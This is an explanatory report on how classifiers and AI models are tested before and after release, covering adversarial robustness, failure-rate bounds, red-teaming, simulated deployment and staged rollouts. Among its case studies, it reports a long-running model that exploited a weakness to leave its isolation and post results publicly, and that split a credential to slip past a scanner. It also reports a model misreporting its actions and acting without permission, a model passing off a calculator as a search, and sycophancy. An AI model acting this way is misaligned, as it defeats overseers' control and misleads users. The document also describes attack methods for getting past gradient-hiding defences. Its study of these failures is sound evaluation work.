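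| Images and budget | Best ordinary model, clean accuracy | Most robust model, clean accuracy | Most robust model, robust accuracy | Break-even share of attacks, equal costs | Break-even share, attacks 100 times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, maximum change 8/255 | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% | 7.3% | 0.08% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | 99.5% | 95.5% | 87.3% | 4.4% | 0.05% |
| CIFAR-100, maximum change 8/255 | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% | 31.9% | 0.47% |
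| ImageNet, maximum change 4/255 | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% | 16.4% | 0.20% |

The assumption that ordinary models score zero under attack is realistic. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, used an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at 8/255. The 99.5% model is a different network, but there is little reason to expect that ordinary training made it robust.

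Few products face attacks on 7% of their inputs, so a robust image classifier is rarely the better choice when all mistakes are equally harmful. The case for one is much stronger when attacks do serious harm. In the ImageNet example, raising the harm of a successful attack from 1 to 100 times that of an ordinary mistake lowers the break-even share of attacked inputs from about one in six to one in 500. The estimate of harm can therefore affect the choice more than several points of accuracy.

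The calculation is too favorable to the robust model in one respect, because robust accuracy is an average over test images, while a real attacker can often choose which image to start from. At 75.28% robust accuracy, an attack succeeds on about a quarter of images. If success on each image were independent, an attacker with five suitable photographs would have a 76% chance that at least one works.

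### What one budget leaves open

Adversarial training teaches a network to withstand changes up to the size allowed in training, but protection can fall quickly against larger ones. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits, allowing the attacker to change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network's accuracy dropped sharply when the attacker could go slightly past 0.3. No classifier could withstand a limit of 0.5, because the attacker could then turn every image into the same uniform grey.

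Some protection carries over to other kinds of change. The same digit network also resisted changes that were fairly large by the Euclidean measure. But a developer cannot assume this will happen, and shifts, blur and stickers differ even more from the changes used in the network's training. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a testing tool that attacks each model under three measures of size and at several budgets, because testing under a single measure can miss a model's worst failures.

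Attacks outside the budget also raise the break-even point. Suppose half the attacks on the CIFAR-10 classifier use changes that defeat the robust model as completely as the ordinary one. The average benefit under attack then falls from 75.28 to 37.64 points, and the break-even share at equal costs rises from 7.3% to 13.6%. Attackers will switch to such changes if they can do so easily, and the robust model may then never break even.

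Robust networks can also be confidently wrong about images that look nothing like a real photograph. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it until a network was at least 90% confident that it showed a given category. They estimated the number of independent directions in which the resulting images varied. By this measure, real CIFAR-10 photographs of one category vary in about 10 directions. The images accepted by the ordinary network varied in about 3,060 of a possible 3,072 directions, and those accepted by the most robust networks still varied in about 250. Most of the accepted images looked like noise to a person, though a few from the most robust networks were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer.

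In November 2026, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues compared classifiers with people more directly in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They used an image generator to create pictures on which two of four robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed. For example, one classifier might be confident that a picture showed a lion, while the other was confident that it showed a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two categories for 1,008 pictures, with ten people judging each.

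The four classifiers matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The majority view of the other participants matched those choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even on pictures where all ten people agreed, the classifiers did no better than chance.

The average of about 50% follows from the design, because when two classifiers give opposite answers, a person must agree with exactly one of them. But individual classifiers could still have scored far from 50%. In a simulation where people's choices followed one classifier's predictions, that classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9%, far above the actual score of any of the four.

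Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust models that had not been used to create the pictures. These models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, compared with 81.3% agreement between two people. This is consistent with the models' robustness scores, since the generated pictures lay outside the small neighbourhoods of real photographs that adversarial training covers. Among the 17, models with higher robust accuracy showed no clear tendency to agree more with people.

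## What testing before release can show

A developer can run a classifier on a large sample of ordinary inputs and count its mistakes, or have people and programs search for inputs that make it fail. Counting gives a good estimate of how often the classifier will fail in ordinary use, though measuring rarer failures takes a larger sample. Searching finds weaknesses that a sample would miss, but a search may find nothing only because it wasn't good enough.

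### No failures in 3,000 trials

Suppose that a classifier fails on a share p of inputs, and that a developer tests it on n inputs, each picked independently at random from those it will meet in use. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls as p rises, and it reaches 5% at

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

When a classifier has no failures in a test of n inputs, statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on its failure rate. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a test without failures would happen less than 5% of the time.

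After 3,000 trials without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. A service that handles a million inputs a day could still fail 1,000 times a day at that rate. To lower the bound to one in a million, the developer would need 3 million trials without a failure. A single failure in n trials raises the bound from 3/n to 4.7/n, and three failures raise it to 7.8/n.

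### Driverless miles

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles of driving. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

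Even a safe fleet will eventually have a fatal crash, so Kalra and Paddock also asked how far cars must drive to estimate the fatality rate to within 20%. The estimate requires about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. They concluded that test-driving alone cannot show before release that a car is safe enough. Injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate.

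By the end of June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver, which is about the lower figure. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the total above 300 million in late October, according to a Chinese news brief, 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles on 2 December, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (2026) that it was not clear whether this included miles with a human supervisor. Even if nobody died in those 10 million miles, the upper bound on the death rate would still be 30 per 100 million miles, more than 27 times the human rate.

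Waymo's figures imply about three crashes in which somebody was seriously injured or killed, whoever was at fault, compared with about 58 for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. With three such crashes, the upper bound on Waymo's rate is 7.8/271.3, or about 0.03 per million miles. The human rate is 0.21, seven times as high. This is strong evidence that the cars have fewer serious crashes than people do in the places where they now drive.

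The evidence on deaths is weaker, because Waymo reports them in the same category as serious injuries. The comparison with human drivers also leaves out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Waymo updates its software, so miles driven by an old version are evidence about a new one only if the update has not introduced new ways to fail.

Waymo gathered most of this evidence by running a taxi service. Before each release, it has to rely on simpler tests and on a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is reasonable.

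### Failure rates too low to measure

Aircraft designers have long faced a harder version of this problem, because a common target for the most critical flight systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single machine. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no practical amount of testing could establish such a rate.

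They also rejected a popular workaround, which was to run several separately written programs side by side and assume they would rarely fail together. A developer would have to test that assumption, which would take about as long as testing the whole system. Facebook can test the same assumption about its layers of spam defence, because spam is so common that the company can count how often several layers miss the same post.

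In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini gave a more intuitive version of the limit in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible before testing, then a system that has got through n trials without failing has a chance of roughly

n / (n + m)

of getting through m more. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the odds of surviving the next 3,000 are therefore about even, and the chance of surviving a million is about 0.3%. A developer who already has good reasons to trust the system, such as a very simple design or a mathematical proof, can start from a more favourable assumption. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such reasons could ever support a claim as strong as one failure in a billion hours.

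### Why the bound does not cover attacks

The 3/n rule works only if the inputs in use come from the same population as the test inputs. An attacker breaks this condition by choosing the inputs. Suppose a classifier fails on one input in a million. A test of 3,000 random inputs has only a 0.3% chance of including a failure. It will almost certainly find none, and the resulting bound of 0.1% will be correct for ordinary use. But an attacker who finds an input that causes a failure can submit it every time, and the classifier will then fail on all of that attacker's inputs.

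A Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening, which Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026, shows how good the evidence on ordinary use can be. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their scans read by radiologists with or without help from AI. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though that difference could be due to chance.

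Few classifiers have evidence this strong. The trial used real patients and experienced staff, random assignment made the two groups comparable, and the researchers followed the women long enough to count cancers that screening had missed. But nobody in the trial tried to fool the software, so the results do not show how accurate it would be on deliberately altered scans. That may matter little in public screening, where hardly anyone gains from a wrong result, but an insurer using similar software to check claims would need a separate test.

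### Average failure and worst-case failure

In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 229 models with 13 methods and tested each with both random changes and attacks. The table shows four versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The columns for random changes cover only images that the network classified correctly before the changes, while the attack columns cover all test images. AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks.

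| Training method | Clean accuracy | Still correct after random changes of up to 0.03 per value | Still correct after random changes of up to 0.1 per value | Correct under ten-step projected gradient descent | Correct under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 61.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random changes | 94.2% | 99.1% | 82.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Worst of several random changes | 89.9% | 98.7% | 78.6% | 41.8% | 0.0% |
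| Adversarial | 83.8% | 99.6% | 96.6% | 50.9% | 46.3% |

For every image, the attacks found a change that made the ordinary network misclassify it, although the network looks very reliable under small random changes. For about 90% of the images it had classified correctly, at least 99% of the random changes left the answer correct.

Adversarial training gave the best results in both kinds of test, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that there may be little practical need for methods that target only random changes. That depends on how much clean accuracy matters. Multiplying clean accuracy by the share that survives small random changes gives about 93% for the ordinary network and 84% for the adversarially trained one. With the larger changes, these figures fall to about 58% and 81%. A company that expects only small random changes and no attackers would therefore do better with the ordinary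 network.

A developer who tests with only a weak attack can mistake a vulnerable network for a fairly robust one. The network trained on the worst of several random changes classified 41.8% of images correctly under ten steps of projected gradient descent and 33.5% under 20 steps. It classified none correctly under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which directly compares the score of the correct category with the best score among the others.

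### Defences that only hide the gradient

Many published defences looked strong because the attacks used to test them couldn't find the images that fool the network. For example, a program might round every pixel to one of a few levels before passing the image to a network. A tiny change to a pixel usually makes no difference after rounding, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and a gradient attack has no direction to follow, even though images that fool the network still exist.

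*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading conference. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or otherwise unusable, and the researchers defeated six of those completely and one partially. If a defence includes a rounding step, for example, an attacker can run the program with that step but compute the gradient as if the step had left the image unchanged. The resulting gradient is approximate but still points in a useful direction.

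"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" lists signs that a defence is hiding its gradient. One sign is that an attack with a single step does better than an attack with many. Another is that an attacker who doesn't know the network's settings does better than one who does. A third is that an attack sometimes fails even when it can change the input without limit. If any of these happens, something is probably wrong with the attack, and the robust accuracy measured with it means little.

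AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, makes such mistakes less likely by combining four attacks that need no adjustment by the tester:

- Two are versions of projected gradient descent that choose their own step sizes. One uses the ordinary loss, and the other uses a measure of the gaps between the category scores, which still gives a useful gradient when the network is extremely confident.
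- One looks for the smallest change that alters the answer.
- One changes random square patches and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients, so hiding them does not stop it.

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. According to *Auto-ART*, Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one, often by more than ten percentage points.

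A fixed set of attacks can still miss a weakness that is specific to one defence. An adaptive attack is designed to defeat the mechanism a particular defence uses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 published defences, most of which had already undergone some adaptive testing by their proposers. Diffusion purification, another defence, adds noise to an image and then uses an image generator to remove it, which is meant to remove the attack too. *Auto-ART* describes a 2025 study by Kassis and colleagues in which this protection collapsed once they computed the gradient correctly through the generator and tested enough random runs.

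The *Auto-ART* software automates much of this work. It offers more than 50 attacks and begins with two quick checks. One looks for hidden gradients, and the other estimates robustness from how well a network separates the categories internally. The estimate is about 30 times faster than a full attack and ranks roughly nine out of ten pairs of models in the same order as AutoAttack. When the first check reported hidden gradients, it was right 92% of the time. That figure does not measure how many hidden gradients the check misses, which matters more to a developer deciding whether to trust a good result.

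AI agents can also write adaptive attacks. In a 2025 test by Carlini and colleagues, summarised in *Auto-ART*, the best agent broke 75% of defences presented as tidy exercises but only 13% of those in researchers' real code. AI models have since become much better at this work, so the 13% figure is probably out of date. When adaptive attacks take less effort to write, developers can test more thoroughly before release, but attackers benefit just as much afterwards.

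Without a certified guarantee, a measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper limit.

### How long it takes to find a failure

If testers can always find a failure eventually, a developer can measure how long it takes them. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) did this in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* with a classifier that screens the output of a story-writing program. The program reads three sentences of a story and adds a fourth, and the classifier has to reject any addition that injures a character. The researchers chose this task because ordinary people can easily recognise a failure.

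The researchers first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled examples. They then hired people to write descriptions of injuries that it would miss, and trained it on those. Two more rounds of training used automatic paraphrases of the successful attacks and new attacks that people wrote with a software tool. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

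| | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in an ordinary test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless additions rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

The ordinary test detected no improvement, but the time people needed to find a failure doubled. The failures they still found were less blatant, and more often implied an injury than described one. Anyone who kept trying with the tool for half an hour would still usually find a failure.

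Both classifiers rejected about a quarter of the harmless additions to the stories. This hardly affected the stories' quality, because the program could write another sentence. A hospital or a bank could seldom accept so many false positives.

The time attackers take to defeat a system still distinguishes between two systems when attackers can defeat both, and it reflects the effort an attack takes better than the number of queries does. A developer can use it to compare two versions of a system, as long as the same people attack both without knowing which is which. Ziegler and colleagues assigned their testers at random each day for this reason.

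A test result is much less reliable as a prediction of what will happen after release, because it depends on the testers' skill and tools. In the study by Ziegler and colleagues, the tool alone cut the time testers needed to find an adversarial example by 35% to 41%. The classifier had also been trained on the kinds of attack used to test it, so a new kind might work faster.

The number of attackers also matters. Suppose ten testers each spend 40 hours on a system and find nothing. If every hour of effort has the same chance of success, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 3/400 failures per hour, or an average of at least 133 hours per failure. After release, 1,000 equally skilled people could together put in 133 hours in eight minutes. Once one of them succeeds, the others can copy the method.

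### Replaying real conversations

For AI models that hold conversations, a developer can make the test inputs resemble ordinary use by taking them from ordinary use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), published in June, describes how the company does this:

1. It takes recent conversations from ChatGPT users who allow such use of their data and removes identifying details.
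2. It keeps each conversation up to a randomly chosen message from the user and deletes the old model's reply.
3. The new model writes a reply instead.
4. Another AI model checks the replies for 20 known kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool, and an automated audit looks for new kinds.
5. After release, OpenAI makes the same measurements on real conversations and compares them with its forecasts.

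OpenAI tested simulated deployment on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in its GPT-5 series. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, the forecast might have been 15 or 6.7. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues' *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares the method with OpenAI's usual test on difficult prompts. In 13 cases where both methods produced a forecast and the true rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 12 times and the difficult prompts 7 times.

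For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with a simpler forecast, which assumed that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one. This forecast was harder to beat, as the simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but not on average. The simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 comparisons where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need to know about these changes, but nobody can tell in advance which kinds of misbehaviour will change this much.

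The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Despite the poor forecast, an audit of simulated replies would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it.

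Unlike an image classifier, a language model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use. Realistic inputs also help with this problem. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, the model labelled almost 100% of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones.

Simulation is harder when a model acts as an agent, running programs and changing files, because letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to detect. OpenAI used a second model to imitate the responses of those systems, and gave it access to the original files and records of past responses. A third model could barely tell the imitated responses from the real ones, and chose wrongly 49.5% of the time.

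Like any count, the method can miss rare events. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a disastrous failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. The forecasts also left out business customers, uploaded files and software that connects to the models directly, and each simulation covered only one reply.

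Old conversations are even less useful for predicting attacks. They include some attempts to misuse the previous model, but people designed those attempts for that model and its safeguards. Replaying them tests the new model against a fixed set of old attacks, while real attackers will adapt to the new model once they can use it. OpenAI presents the method as a supplement to red-teaming.

### What outside evaluators can establish

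Outside evaluators have less reason than the developer to stop testing once the results look good. When Croce and Hein re-tested other researchers' defences, they found that the reported robust accuracy was nearly always too high. They could discover this because they had the models and could compute gradients on them. An evaluator who can only submit inputs and read the answers has a harder task and often just a few weeks to do it.

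Outsiders can also estimate ordinary failure rates, although less accurately than the developer. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Forecasts from the public data were correct about which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders also usually cannot read a model's private reasoning. Without it, the average error for deceptive and similar behaviour was a factor of 3.1 instead of 2.5, though that difference could be due to chance.

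An outside evaluator can disprove a claim that a system resists certain attacks by finding one that works, but a failed search shows only that the system withstood that evaluator with the time and access available. A failed search is more informative when evaluators have more access, but they also need something definite to check. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a similar point.

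Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control do not exist yet either. A good score on a company's own safety tests may mean only that the model learned in training to do well on them. Huo reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic are expanding their work with outside evaluators, though questions remain about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

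Outsiders can check driverless cars more easily. Waymo publishes its mileage and a list of its crashes, which it must report to the US road safety regulator, so any researcher can recalculate the rates. An AI company could similarly publish its forecast for each kind of misbehaviour before release and the measured rate afterwards. To verify the measured rate, an evaluator would need access to private conversations or to a trustworthy sample of them.

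## Releasing in stages and correcting in use

A developer who cannot find every failure before release can still limit the harm from those that remain. Suppose a system makes N decisions a day, and a new version raises its error rate by d. If the developer gives the new version a share s of the decisions and takes T days to notice the problem and withdraw it, the number of extra errors is

N · s · d · T.

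Releasing in stages keeps s small at first. Monitoring, and a quick way back to the old version, keep T short.

### Silent running, small releases and rollback

The safest way to begin is to run the new classifier silently alongside the old one. Both receive the same live inputs, but the system acts only on the old one's answers and logs the new one's. The developer can then compare the two without exposing anyone to the new classifier's mistakes. A silent run cannot test how staff or users will react to the new answers, or how attackers will adapt to them.

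Next, the developer gives the new version to a small share of users. Choosing them at random makes everyone else a fair comparison group. Choosing trusted users is safer but less informative. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that in June 2026 OpenAI first offered its GPT-5.6 model only to customers the US government had cleared. Such customers are less likely to misuse a model, so the developer learns little from them about what will happen when everyone has it.

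Monitoring can mean counting complaints and overturned decisions, watching for jumps in the share of inputs the classifier flags, and checking a random sample by hand. AI companies also monitor their models with software. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system for the company's own research. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every word or word fragment and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system finding a problem. When an alert is among the most serious, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

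If something goes wrong, the developer returns everyone to the previous version, which is called a rollback. The developer then uses the failures as training examples for the next version and as tests that every later version has to pass. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company re-tests the model with jailbreaks found in earlier rounds. Some companies also pay outsiders who report flaws privately, which gives anyone who finds an attack a reason not to use or sell it.

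### How long an increase in errors can go unnoticed

If a system makes ten million decisions a day, a new version that raises the error rate by 0.1 percentage points causes 10,000 extra errors daily. It causes only 100 if it handles 1% of the decisions.

To notice the increase, the developer has to compare labelled decisions, meaning decisions for which somebody has established the right answer. If the old error rate is p₁ and the new one is p₂, the number needed from each version is about

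n = 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The factor 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. Detecting a rise from 2% to 2.5% takes about 14,000 labelled decisions in each group, while a rise from 2% to 2.1% takes about 315,000.

Labelling is often the slow part. If reviewers can check 1,000 decisions a day from each group, they need two weeks to detect the rise to 2.5%. By then, a version handling 1% of decisions has made 7,000 extra errors, and one handling all of them would have made 700,000. At the same pace, reviewers would need more than ten months to detect the rise to 2.1%.

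A small release mainly limits the extra errors a system makes while the correct answers are delayed. If those answers were available immediately, the size of the release would matter much less. The system would process 14,000 decisions in about three and a half hours at 1% of traffic, or two minutes at full traffic, and would make about 70 extra errors either way.

Silent running can greatly reduce the labelling. When two binary classifiers disagree, exactly one is wrong, and cases where they agree do not affect the difference between their error rates. Suppose they disagree on 1% of inputs, and the new one is wrong in three-quarters of them. Its error rate is then half a percentage point higher, and the developer could detect this with the same reliability by running about 3,100 inputs through both and checking about 31 disagreements by hand.

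None of this helps much with rare disasters. Suppose a classifier makes ten million decisions a day and the new version fails badly once in a million. A week at 1% of traffic has only an even chance of including at least one such failure, while full release would bring about ten a day.

### OpenAI's case for learning from release

OpenAI has published arguments for gradual release since 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (internal settings). It said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold the full model because people might use it to produce fake news, spam or abuse. It published a much smaller version in February and one with 345 million parameters in May, and shared the two larger versions with selected partners. OpenAI intended this "staged release" to give people time to study each model and its effects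 before the next came out.

OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model about nine months after first announcing it. By then, a survey had found that people rated its text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version, so releasing the full model seemed to add little risk. Another partner had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse, but it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. It expected misuse to become more likely as such models grew more reliable.

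By March 2025, OpenAI thought its caution over GPT-2 had come from a mistaken view of how AI would progress. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking) to arrive in a sudden jump, which would justify treating weak systems with exaggerated caution. It now expected a series of gradual improvements. On that view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", because releasing each system reveals how people misuse it, gives society time to adapt and teaches the developer how to make the next one safe.

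Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who helped write the GPT-2 announcement, accused the company of rewriting its history. Fortune (2025) reported that he also thought the new text favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The 2019 posts give some support to his complaint about history, because they describe a gradual release meant for learning, much like the policy OpenAI later presented as a departure.

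The argument for learning from release depends on how much one system differs from the next. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, the worst new failure will probably be only slightly worse than those the developer has already handled. After a large jump in ability, the first failure could be a catastrophe. OpenAI makes some allowance for this in its 2025 text, which mentions restricting a risky model to trusted users or a controlled setting, or releasing only the model's outputs. Its separate *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

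OpenAI's most detailed example is in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026). The company had given some of its staff access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. In one test, the model had instructions to post its results only to an internal chat. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the software meant to isolate it, then posted the results to a public website. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later.

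The existing tests had missed this behaviour, partly because each step could look acceptable on its own. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It also trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can stop a session. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion over the next several weeks.

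This is good evidence that real use exposes failures that tests miss. It is weaker evidence that the repair worked, because OpenAI replayed only a small set of cases and based the new tests on the same kind of incident.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, but it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

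OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several checks that the update went through before release. Automated tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had published guidelines against sycophancy in the model, but its release process included no test for it. The company weighed the testers' doubts against the favourable results and released the update.

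A larger trial would probably not have helped, because OpenAI judged the model partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favour agreeable answers. The update had also introduced a training signal based on these ratings. A model that had learned to please people would do well in the trial because of the fault that the trial needed to find.

Correction was fast once OpenAI recognised the problem:

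| Date (2025) | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable and, late that night, changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

OpenAI extended the update from its first ordinary users to all users in about a day, but took about three days to recognise the fault. A slower release would have exposed fewer people in that time.

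OpenAI afterwards promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the metrics looked good. It added tests for sycophancy, planned an extra trial stage for volunteers in some cases, and said it would announce even minor updates. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had trained and released a model whose goals clearly differed from those the company wanted it to have.

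### The release that OpenAI called off in September 2026

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two areas of internal testing. It was not always honest about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside services when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

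Here a test stopped the model before release, so it never had to be withdrawn from customers. But the long-running model had shown similar behaviour in use a few months earlier, which may have helped OpenAI know what to test for. The decision also fits the promise OpenAI made after the GPT-4o update, although it is easier to stop a release over a clear drop in test scores than over a tester's unease.

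Outside experts mostly welcomed the decision. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared releasing such a model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Baronchelli added that testing one AI agent alone cannot always predict how a group will behave. The published information, Baronchelli said, did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford argued that such decisions should not depend on a company's voluntary process. Barez also warned that training a model to pass the tests it failed may not fix the underlying fault.

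### The Epic sepsis model

GPT-4o's faults were found within days because hundreds of millions of people were talking to it. Faults in a hospital classifier took much longer to find. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital software, released a program that scored patients every 15 minutes for their risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill within days. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the program.

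Three years later, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the scores from 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The program missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%) while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It identified just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly, the group for whom an alert is most useful.

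A common measure of such programs is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than one without it, where 50% is guessing. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the Michigan team found 63%. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* traces much of the difference to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The program could therefore get credit for recognising what doctors already suspected. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a follow-up in which the program did no better than guessing when it had only data from before patients received tests or treatment.

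Epic released a revised version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 healthcare organisations were using it by August 2025, but more than 100 still had the original. The correction was therefore still incomplete seven years after the original's release and four years after the Michigan study.

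Wong, Currey and colleagues compared the versions at four health systems, where the original kept running silently after the new one took over the alerts. The new version did better at every site, scoring 82% to 92% on the ranking measure, compared with 65% to 84% for the original. The table shows the new version's results with each site's threshold set to catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the study.

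| Health system | Ranking measure | Threshold needed (0 to 100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 82% | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 85% | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory | 90% | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 92% | 35 | 20% | 21 |

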